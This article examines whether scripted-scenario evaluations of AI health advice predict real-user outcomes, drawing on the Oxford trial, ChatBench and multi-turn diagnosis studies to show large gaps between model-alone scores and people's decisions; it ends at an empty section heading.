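# Do scripted-scenario evaluations predict how AI advice performs with real users?

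## Scripted scenarios and what it means for them to predict real use

A scripted scenario, which medical researchers call a vignette, is a written case with a fixed set of facts and an answer that experts agreed on in advance. To judge an AI model's advice, evaluators give the model the whole description and compare its reply with the experts' answer. Most of the examples come from medicine, where doctors can often agree on what a set of symptoms calls for, but the method works just as well for physics problems or tax questions.

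People who ask a chatbot about their own problems give it only the facts they choose to mention, in their own words, then read the reply and decide what to do. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts the outcome it stands in for. In this case, it is how well scores on scripted scenarios forecast the way those conversations turn out.

Many people now use chatbots for health advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use them monthly for health information, up from 17% two years before.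 In an earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional.

The companies that build the models also rely on scenarios. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask its chatbot health questions, and the company measures progress with physician-written scenarios and marking schemes, along with hands-on testing by physicians before release.

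### One case and its score

*Computer-assisted diagnosis* tested an early version of ChatGPT on 45 cases. In one, a 45-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pain in his left flank that began suddenly an hour ago and runs down toward the groin. He is writhing, no position helps, and he has nausea and vomiting. The expert answer gives both a diagnosis (kidney stones) and a disposition (emergency care). Disposition means the level of care to choose, on a scale from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance.

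The researchers rewrote the case as a message from the man's spouse asking what was likely causing his symptoms. ChatGPT suggested an abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery), kidney stones, diverticulitis or a gut problem such as appendicitis, and advised seeking medical attention immediately. The researchers marked the diagnosis correct because kidney stones were among the top three suggestions. They also marked the triage (the judgement of how urgently someone needs care) correct because, under their marking scheme, "immediately" counted as a recommendation of emergency care. Telling the couple to wait a week would have been under-triage, which is advice less urgent than the expert answer. Over-triage is advice more urgent than the expert answer, such as sending someone with a common cold to hospital.

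Diagnosis and triage are marked separately, so a reply can earn one mark and miss the other. For a four-year-old with a week of stomach pain and bloody diarrhoea, ChatGPT suspected contaminated food but did not name the expert diagnosis, haemolytic uraemic syndrome, so it lost the mark for diagnosis. It earned the mark for triage by recommending the child's paediatrician, an urgent care centre or an emergency room as soon as possible. The parent would still have had to choose between these three quite different options.

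The researchers also asked follow-up questions that a worried relative might not ask. One case describes a woman with acute liver failure after taking too much of a common painkiller. ChatGPT first advised medical attention "as soon as possible" if her symptoms persisted or got worse. The researchers asked how quickly, received much the same phrase, and then asked outright about the emergency department. ChatGPT then suggested going there, and the case counted as correct triage. A relative who stopped after the first reply would have received weaker advice than the advice that was marked correct. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but evaluators still mark replies in broadly this way.

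### Why evaluators use scenarios, and where the method came from

Evaluators accept this artificiality because the alternatives are difficult. Logs of real conversations are plentiful, but they seldom contain the correct answer, and readers often cannot tell what the user wanted. With a scripted scenario, the evaluator knows the answer in advance. Every model is tested on the same case, so differences in scores reflect the models rather than differences in who asked them what. A model that misses a blood clot in an invented patient's lung also harms no one, whereas a trial in which real patients act on untested advice needs safeguards, consent and a lot of time.

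The cases in the ChatGPT test come from *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), a study in *The BMJ* of 23 symptom checkers. These are websites and apps that take in a person's symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on where to seek care, or both. Of the 45 cases, 15 needed emergency care (such as a pulmonary embolism), 15 needed non-emergency care (such as an ear infection) and 15 needed only self-care (such as a viral cold). Kopka and Feufel (2026) describe the procedure in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. The cases came from medical sources that included teaching textbooks. Two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a researcher with no other part in the study typed the cases into the tools. Each tool's score was the share of cases it got right.

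Other researchers reused the procedure and often the cases. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) ran the same 45 cases through 22 apps in 2020 to see whether the apps had improved, and found that on average they had not. Researchers later gave language models the same test with lightly reworded cases.

Newer tests are more elaborate. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases built from existing medical dialogues and consultations. Each case gives the model the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model should do one of four things: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend seeing a clinician, or recommend urgent care. For example, it should ask for more information if the patient says only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" A second AI model classifies each free-text reply as one of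 the four actions. Two people checked 120 of these classifications; one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%.

This is much closer to a conversation than a textbook paragraph is, but the patient is still scripted and supplies the missing facts on cue. Hua and colleagues accordingly state that their score, which records the action a reply communicated for a given text, does not establish clinical safety. Kopka and Feufel make a similar point about scenario tests in general. They say these tests measure "technical accuracy" and treat them as a way to pick out tools that deserve a study with users and, after that, a clinical trial.

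### Four scores

Comparing a scenario test with real use takes a few definitions. The model-alone score is how often the model is right when it receives the whole scenario directly. The user-assisted score is how often people are right in their final answer after consulting the model. It grades the person's decision, so a perfect reply that the person misreads counts as a failure, and a poor reply that the person sensibly ignores can count as a success. Two differences matter most:

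interaction gap = model-alone score − user-assisted score

uplift = user-assisted score − score of comparable people without the model

The uplift is the score of people using the model minus the score of people working without it. The interaction gap is the model's score on its own minus the score of people using it. Each comparison needs the same cases and the same marking for both scores. The uplift and the gap add up to the model's lead over people working without it, so the uplift is the part of that lead that reaches users and the gap is the part that doesn't. A model can be far better than the public at naming the right level of care and still give the public no help, if the gap is as large as the lead.

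The gap can also be negative, when people catch errors that the model makes alone. The meaning of uplift depends on what people without the model are allowed to use. Uplift is easier to show over people who have only their own judgement than over people with a search engine, but the second comparison is usually more relevant because almost anyone with a phone can search the web.

### Who is asking the question

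Studies of AI advice differ in who or what plays the user. In the simplest design there is no user. A researcher or a program pastes in the script, and the result is a model-alone score. Other studies use a simulated user, which is an AI model instructed to play the person seeking help. It is given the facts of the case and reveals them over several turns. This is a cheap way to include the back-and-forth of conversation, but a machine rather than a person chooses what to mention and how to phrase it.

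A role-playing participant is a real person who consults the model about a case they were given to read. The participant words the questions, interprets the answers and chooses what to do, and because the case has an agreed answer, researchers can still mark the result. The best-known study of this kind is an Oxford trial with nearly 1,300 participants. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that participants who used a language model made no better decisions than those who relied on their usual sources.

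A role-playing participant reads a tidy paragraph in which somebody else has already decided which symptoms to include, whereas a person with real chest pain has to notice what matters, may be frightened, knows their own medical history and will pay for the taxi to the hospital. These differences could raise or lower the score. Real patients may leave out more, but they can also answer follow-up questions that the scripted paragraph doesn't cover, and they have a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. Real cases are harder to score because no expert has agreed on the answer beforehand, so researchers have to establish afterwards what the right decision was.

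### Four things a score might predict

"Does the scenario score predict real use?" runs together several questions, and they can have different answers.

Whether scripted scenarios predict real use can mean four different things. The first is about level, or whether a model that gets 90% of cases right alone leads about 90% of the people who consult it to get them right. A health service needs this number to estimate how many callers will end up in the wrong place. The second is about ranking, or whether the model with the higher model-alone score also produces the higher user-assisted score. That is enough for someone who has already decided to offer a chatbot and only has to choose which one. The third is about which cases go wrong. A developer looking for faults hopes that the scenarios the model fails are the ones where users get bad results. The fourth is about uplift, or whether people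 do better with the chatbot than without it, which anyone deciding whether to offer one needs to know.

An invented example shows how these come apart. Take 100 cases and 300 people, each of whom reads one case. A hundred people consult model A, a hundred consult model B and a hundred use no AI, so that each case has one reader in every group. (With real groups of this size a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Suppose here that the figures are exact.)

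| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone score | 90% | 70% |
| User-assisted score | 55% | 48% |
| People without AI | 50% | 50% |
| Interaction gap | 35 points | 22 points |
| Uplift | +5 points | −2 points |

The scenario test ranks the models correctly, since A scores higher than B both alone and with users. But it greatly overestimates how well they perform with users, by 35 percentage points for A and 22 for B. Because the errors differ, subtracting the same number of points from both scores would not correct them. An evaluator who subtracted A's 35-point error from B's score would predict 35% for B with users, but the actual result is 48%.

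The failure to predict uplift is more troubling. Model B alone scores 20 points higher than the unaided public, but people who consult it do slightly worse than people who don't. Its model-alone score gives no indication of this.

On its own, Model A misses ten cases, while its users miss 45. So at least 35 of the cases that users miss are ones the model solves when it has the full script. A developer who studied only the model's own mistakes would never look at these cases. The same is true whenever the interaction gap is large, however good the scenarios are.

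Real data exist for all four questions, though from outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot's help, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

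Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on its own does not predict its accuracy with users. This is plainly right about the level of the scores. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many published tests require, its score differed from the user-assisted score by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. The gap also varied by model. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, but people using Llama did not do worse than Llama alone, apparently because Llama made more mistakes for them to catch.

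The ranking held up better. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models were tested alone and by 9 with users, or by 5 when people had first tried the question themselves. The 25-point gap made this an easy test of whether a ranking carries over to users, and models only a few points apart could well swap places.

Across questions, the correlation between the model-alone and user-assisted scores was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. It would have been around 0.9 if users had reproduced the model's accuracy. The correlation between model-alone scores and improvement over people working alone was weaker, about 0.26. Chang and colleagues also predicted each question's user-assisted score from both the model's accuracy and that of unaided people, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 in the two versions of the study. These predictions account for roughly 30 to 40% of the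 variation between questions. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each question had a limited number of answers, but much of it could come from what people type and how they interpret the reply.

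## The Oxford trial: ten medical cases with and without human users

The Oxford trial made the same kind of comparison for medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups and gave each person up to two of ten written cases. Three groups each had to consult a different language model, while the control group could use any source they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the ten cases directly to the models, so the interaction gap and the uplift can both be calculated on the same cases.

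### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote the cases, starting from clinical summaries by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. They chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without medical vocabulary. The mildest were a common cold, allergic rhinitis (hay fever is one form) and tinnitus, and the most dangerous were a pulmonary embolism and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The other five were anaemia, gallstones, kidney stones, pneumonia and ulcerative colitis. The doctors revised each case until all three agreed on which of five dispositions was best. The options were modelled on the National Health Service (NHS): self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance.

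In the haemorrhage case, the participant plays a 20-year-old man who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. He has a degree in electrical engineering and no long-term illness. Every case includes extra details like these, because real patients also have to work out which facts matter.

Four other doctors then read the cases without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions they would consider. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four had named it. Their combined lists always included the condition on which the first three doctors had based the case.

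For each case, participants chose which of the five healthcare services they needed. They were then asked to explain why and to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant. The researchers marked this second answer correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings.

The models were GPT-4o, which the public was most likely to be using at the time; Meta's Llama 3, which developers can download and build into medical tools; and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which model they had. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS website. Some people in each group did not follow their instructions, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, the trial strictly measures the effect of telling people to use a language model.

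The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. They matched each group to the make-up of the UK population and recruited until each group had 600 answers. They replaced 98 participants because a technical fault had left them without replies from the model. A few such faults may remain in the data. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a reanalysis of twelve of the trial's dialogues, mentions a missing response that one rater took for a technical problem and the other for hostility. Another 101 people dropped out partway through, but the numbers were similar across groups, at 20 to 30 each, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

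The researchers registered their plan for the human part of the trial in advance. They added the tests of the models alone later, to help interpret the results. The interaction gap therefore comes from an unplanned comparison, unlike the uplift.

### Results for each group

To get the model-alone scores, the researchers ran each case through each model 60 times and asked it the same two questions the participants had to answer.

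| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Names a relevant condition, person's answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | about 47% |
| Right disposition, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Right disposition, person's answer | about 44% | about 44% | about 42% | about 42% |

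Bean and colleagues give 34.5% and 44.2% as upper limits for the people using models. The separate disposition figures for the four groups are reconstructed from the paper's significance tests and its overall rate of 43.0%, and could be off by a percentage point or so. The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's article *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which covers an earlier version of the study.

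The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using them did so about a third of the time, clearly less often than the control group. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the share who succeed divided by the share who fail, so the control group did not succeed 1.76 times as often. If 47% of the control group succeeded, their odds were 47/53, or 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of 0.50 for the people using models, or about one success for every two failures. The control group was also better at naming "red flag" conditions, the more serious ones on the doctors' lists.

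For dispositions, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and none of the three groups using them differed significantly from the control group. All four groups did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, but most of their answers were still wrong.

The interaction gap is therefore about 61 percentage points for conditions but only about 13 for dispositions. One reason is that the models alone were less accurate on dispositions, which left less room for a drop. Even if every participant had passed on all the facts and done exactly what the model recommended, 44% of their choices would still have been wrong. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggests that this weakness comes from the models' training. They learn mainly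 from textbooks and case reports, she says, and get much less exposure to the looser decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

On dispositions, the models alone beat the control group by about 14 points, but people using them beat it by only about 1. On conditions, the models alone beat the control group by about 48 points, but people using them scored about 13 points below it.

The trial also gives some evidence on whether scores on scripted scenarios rank models correctly. GPT-4o alone chose the right disposition 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 alone, but their users did about equally well. By contrast, in ChatBench, the test with maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, GPT-4o kept part of its 25-point lead when people were involved. Chance could explain some of the Oxford result, since the trial had only three models and the groups of users differed by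 only a few points. Still, choosing GPT-4o over Llama 3 because of its disposition score would have gained little or nothing for these users.

### Where GPT-4o's correct answers went

For conditions, the researchers also measured an intermediate stage. They checked whether the model had mentioned at least one condition on the doctors' list during each conversation.

GPT-4o alone named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers. In conversations with participants, it mentioned one 65.7% of the time, a drop of 29.0 percentage points. At most 34.5% of the participants' final answers contained one, a further drop of at least 31.2 points, for a total of at least 60.2.

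Llama 3 followed much the same pattern, losing 32.2 points at the first stage and at least 32.5 at the second. Command R+ lost 17.6 points at the first stage but at least 38.7 at the second. It scored lowest of the three when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Even so, its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues interpret the two losses as failures of communication. Participants did not give the model all the information it needed (the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely), and then did not include the model's correct suggestions in their answers. This interpretation is reasonable, but the three percentages do not count the same answers at successive stages, so the size of each loss depends on how one accounts for this.

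The model-alone figure comes from separate runs in which the researchers explicitly asked for a list of conditions. A participant might have asked only whether to go to hospital, or whether stress could be the cause. GPT-4o might then not have named the condition even if the participant had given it all the relevant facts. Some of the first 29 points may therefore come from the questions people asked rather than from symptoms they left out.

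The second stage has the opposite complication. People could name a relevant condition that the model had never mentioned, because they already knew about it or had looked it up. Suppose that 34 of 100 people answered correctly, 5 of them without the model's help. The model mentioned a relevant condition to about 66 people, and only 29 of those would have used it. So 37 people would have passed over a correct suggestion, rather than the 32 found by subtracting 34 from 66.

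A proper analysis would follow each conversation separately and record whether the model mentioned a relevant condition and whether the same user then listed it. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can do this analysis.

### How many conditions the models could list

The marking rule for conditions is a more serious problem for the 60-point gap. One match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list had a better chance of being marked correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, even though the question asked for all of them. Bean and colleagues do not give the average for the models alone in the paper's main text or methods.

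The models' lists were probably longer. In conversation, the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, often to people who had not asked for a full list. A direct request to name every relevant condition would tend to produce more.

Under this rule, naming more conditions could raise a score considerably. Suppose each condition a person names has a 40% chance of being on the doctors' list, independently of the others. Someone who names one condition is marked correct 40% of the time, while someone with the same medical knowledge who names five is marked correct 92% of the time, because the chance that all five miss is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Real guesses are not independent. The models may well have put the right condition first in most cases, but a score of 94.9% under this rule does not establish that they did.

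The 60-point figure therefore probably overstates how much people lost by using the model through a conversation. Scoring only the first one or two conditions on each model's list would measure the overstatement. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because people in all four groups filled in the same form, although the control group may have written slightly longer lists.

Dispositions do not have this problem, because the models and the participants each chose one of five options, only one of which was right. The 13-point gap is therefore the better estimate of how much accuracy was lost between the model's answer and the person's decision. It also bears most directly on the care a patient would receive.

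### Exam questions and users' results

Developers often cite exam scores as evidence of a model's medical knowledge, and Bean and colleagues tested whether such scores would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones that mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists. For each case, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the scores of the people who had used that model for the same case.

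Ten cases, three models and two kinds of answer gave 60 comparisons between a model's exam score and its users' score. The exam score was higher in 56 of them, including all 30 for conditions. The models mostly reached the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

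The exam score was therefore a very poor predictor of how well people would do. Bean and colleagues also report that exam scores and users' scores were largely uncorrelated, which would mean that exam questions cannot be used to identify which cases will cause trouble. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Only six exam questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with subarachnoid haemorrhage, and with six questions a single extra correct answer moves the score by about 17 percentage points. A question also only had to mention the condition to be included, so it could have tested something quite different from recognising the condition in a description of symptoms. A weak correlation is therefore not very surprising.

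A closer test would compare each model's own score on a case, such as gallstones, with the scores of the people who used that model for the same case. The main article doesn't include that correlation. It includes one for conversations in which an AI model played the patient, and those also predicted people's scores poorly.

### Are people better off without a chatbot?

On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots" and should rely on online searches or their own judgement. In the paper, they conclude more cautiously that people using models were worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

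The trial supports the stronger claim for naming conditions, at least with these models and cases, but not for choosing care. The groups' scores for choosing care were within about two points of each other, and with 600 answers per group the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction. Choosing care is arguably more important than naming the condition, because a man with a brain haemorrhage will be seen by a doctor if he goes to hospital thinking he has a migraine, but not if he correctly guesses the haemorrhage and stays at home.

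Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the study, warned in the press release announcing the results that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous, in part because it may fail to recognise when somebody needs urgent help. Some individual conversations support her warning. For example, GPT-4o told one participant with the haemorrhage case to rest in a dark room. Across the whole trial, though, people in all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, including the control group, who did not use a model. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group did. A randomly drawn answer from GPT-4o's users would be more urgent than one from the control group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Bean and colleagues do not treat this difference as statistically significant. The trial gives no sign that the models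 made under-triage worse than a search engine would have.

The control group also had a good alternative to the models. They could look up their symptoms on the NHS website, and the five options they chose from were NHS services. Matching them is harder than matching people who have nothing to consult. In a country without a free and trusted public health website, the same models might have given people more of an advantage, though the trial cannot show this.

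A company that judged its chatbot by users' opinions would have missed these problems. GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing care and were worse at naming conditions.

### What the results mean for newer models

The researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026, so all three models are now old. The trial did not include any reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. As The Decoder notes, the researchers also connected to the models directly, without the background instructions that shape how a product like ChatGPT responds to users.

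An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that the company had retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial and that its current models are much better at health questions. According to data from the spokesperson, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, argues in the same article that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, since doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms to mention.

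Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and expect newer or more specialised models to score higher on medical tests. They say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better, or whether the gap between the models' scores and the users' would grow. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were already so accurate that it would be hard to improve their medical knowledge, and that "the problem was interaction with people."

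That description is fair for the condition scores, where even the weakest model was right more than 90% of the time, but it fits the dispositions much less well. Llama 3 chose the wrong level of care in about half of its answers even when given the entire case, so a better model could have given much better advice before any user was involved.

Follow-up questions, such as where the pain is and how quickly it came on, may recover some of the 29 points that GPT-4o lost when people described the cases themselves. The second loss needs a different remedy, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition and the person left it out of the answer.

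## What people leave out and how their wording changes the answer

In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o scored 29 points lower when participants described the cases themselves, partly because of what they typed. A person can leave out a fact, report it wrongly, ask a question too narrow to reach the real problem, or word the same facts in a way that changes the model's answer. Scenario tests that give the model a finished description don't measure these effects.

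### Four ways to lose information

The simplest way users change the answer is by leaving out a fact. Bean and colleagues print a conversation in which a participant assigned the gallstones case consulted Command R+ without mentioning the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which point towards gallstones. People do the same with their own problems, often because they don't know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in large collections of real chatbot conversations, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

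People also misreport facts. *MTDiag* (2026), a collection of diagnostic conversations for testing models, lists errors of comprehension, recall and expression among the mistakes patients make when giving their history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with an error of expression. A scripted 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", meaning alcohol. OpenAI's model took him to mean water and replied that small sips were a good idea.

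A closed question can lead to incomplete advice even when the person has left nothing out. Several Oxford participants mainly asked questions like "Could this be related to stress?" A model can accurately answer yes, give some advice about stress, and never mention the dangerous condition.

Models can give different advice when the same facts are worded differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave models patient messages with typos, extra spaces and informal language. The models changed some of their treatment recommendations, even though none of these edits altered the patient's medical condition.

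### Thirty conversations from the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the trial's 1,800 conversations, one picked at random for each pairing of a model with a case. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting. In the other nine, the model had only the incomplete account.

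Nine out of 30 is 30%, but the sample is so small that the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The three models scored an average of 26 points lower in the conversations than with the full script, so omissions on this scale could explain most of the drop. They may not, because a model can sometimes guess the condition from partial facts and can miss it even when it has all of them.

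The models also mishandled facts they did receive. Two replies expanded on a single term that had little to do with the case, "pre-eclampsia" (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two other conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. One user got both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the trial was limited to UK residents.

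Users also varied. One seems to have held facts back to check the model's suggestions against them afterwards, which would have left the model with less information. Another user, working on the kidney stones case, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to the right conclusion.

The best-known example from the trial is a pair of conversations about the brain haemorrhage. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of a model responding inconsistently to very similar messages.

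However, only the participant who got the correct advice said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the advice may have differed more because of this omission than because of wording. Chance may also have played a part, since GPT-4o's answers to the same message can vary. Sending both messages many times, with and without the sudden onset, would separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the first reply was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and the reply could have included a question about how the headache began.

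### The history-taking that a written case has already had

Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and doctors ask questions to fill in what's missing. Hua and colleagues argue that scenario tests skip this work. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague, played-down or mistaken complaint and a description that a clinician can use. The writer of a scripted case has already closed that gap by choosing the relevant symptoms, putting them in order and dropping the patient's own wrong theory. A high score on such cases therefore can't show that the model handles first contact with a patient safely.

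In a 1975 study of 80 new hospital outpatients, doctors reached the diagnosis that was ultimately accepted in 66 cases (about 83%) after reading the referral letter and taking the history. This suggests that the letter and the conversation with the patient together give a doctor most of what they need for a diagnosis. But the patients came with a letter and trained doctors took their histories, so the study didn't measure how much the patients would have conveyed unaided.

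Hua and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four physician-written cases that open with a short message and reveal the danger over later turns. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". By the end the patient has disclosed diabetes, a skipped insulin injection, belly pain and odd breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In July 2026 the researchers ran each case twice on each model, once with no special instruction and once with a general one. The general instruction was to ask, before giving advice, the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed, to correct unsafe plans, to recommend a suitable level of care and to write a short summary for a clinician.

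| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan after the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

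The exception was a case that opened with "chest hurt". All three models responded to it with emergency warnings and questions, even without the instruction. They gave premature advice mostly when the opening message sounded harmless, which is also when the patient is most likely to have misjudged the danger.

Early advice is not always bad, and the models usually recommended suitably cautious care once they had the relevant facts. But a sick person may read the advice about toast and bananas and close the chat before reaching the question about medical conditions at the bottom.

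A fixed script also reveals the crucial facts on schedule, whatever the model asks. In 12 further runs, Hua and colleagues used an AI-simulated patient who gave medical details only when asked, until a scripted message described an unsafe plan and revealed the danger. Before that message, the patient disclosed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the case of a sore calf, the patient mentioned the long car ride, which raises the risk of a blood clot, in all six runs. The instruction reliably made the models ask questions before advising, but not about diabetes.

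These results come from four cases, with one run per model and condition and no doctors for comparison, so they aren't enough to estimate how often chatbots miss something important. They do show that a model can interpret skipped insulin correctly, and so do well on a written case about it, but still fail to ask whether a vomiting patient has diabetes.

### When facts are missing or arrive late

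Larger experiments have removed facts systematically. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of open-ended health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would point out the gap, qualify its advice or ask for more information. When GPT-5.5 graded the replies, the share that gave a confident answer anyway ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When only graders from other companies were used, the range was 8% to 33%, and GPT-5.5's own rate rose from 14% to 30%.

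Those rates are probably too low. Two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 replies appropriate, while the four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The messages were also shortened crudely. Of the 33 different shortened messages in that sample, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 still contained enough to answer, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help rather than a clinical decision. A broken word strongly suggests that something is missing. An omission should be harder to notice when a person forgets to mention diabetes, because the message looks complete.

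Afrasyab also ran a cleaner test with 100 medical exam questions. The four models answered 92% to 96% correctly when they had the whole question. Afrasyab then removed the patient's description and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models still picked a medical answer 10% to 20% of the time, even though the prompt included a note that such an option might be correct.

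Some facts reach the model late. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks such as programming and maths problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

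Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from about 90% when one message contained all the facts to 65% when the facts came gradually. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much larger. Laban and Hayashi found that the models made early assumptions about the missing details, proposed full solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on those solutions.

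*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 1,035 medical cases and 11 models. The researchers first showed each model the multiple-choice question, told it to wait to answer until it had enough information, and then revealed the case piece by piece. More than 55% of the answers came within the first two turns. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer, which could matter for people who begin by pasting in a blood test.

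The results for four of the models on 600 exam cases show how much the first answer suffered and how much the models recovered:

| | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Gave no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% |

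GPT-5-mini and o4-mini recovered almost completely once they had all the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also accurate when it answered, but it gave no final answer in about a fifth of the cases. Med42, an older model adapted for medicine, stayed far below its score on the whole case. So the newer general models did not get lost in the way Laban and Hayashi describe. However, the answer options stayed in view throughout, which probably makes it easier to change course than when working from a half-written program.

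Training may remove much of the remaining problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training five models on their own behaviour with complete instructions largely closed the gap, at least on tests of this kind with about 100 problems per task.

In these experiments, though, the model eventually gets every fact. The nine Oxford participants who never added to their incomplete opening message didn't reach that stage, so the accuracy of the first answer is a better guide to their case than the accuracy of the last. GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to complete cases.

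### The same facts in different words

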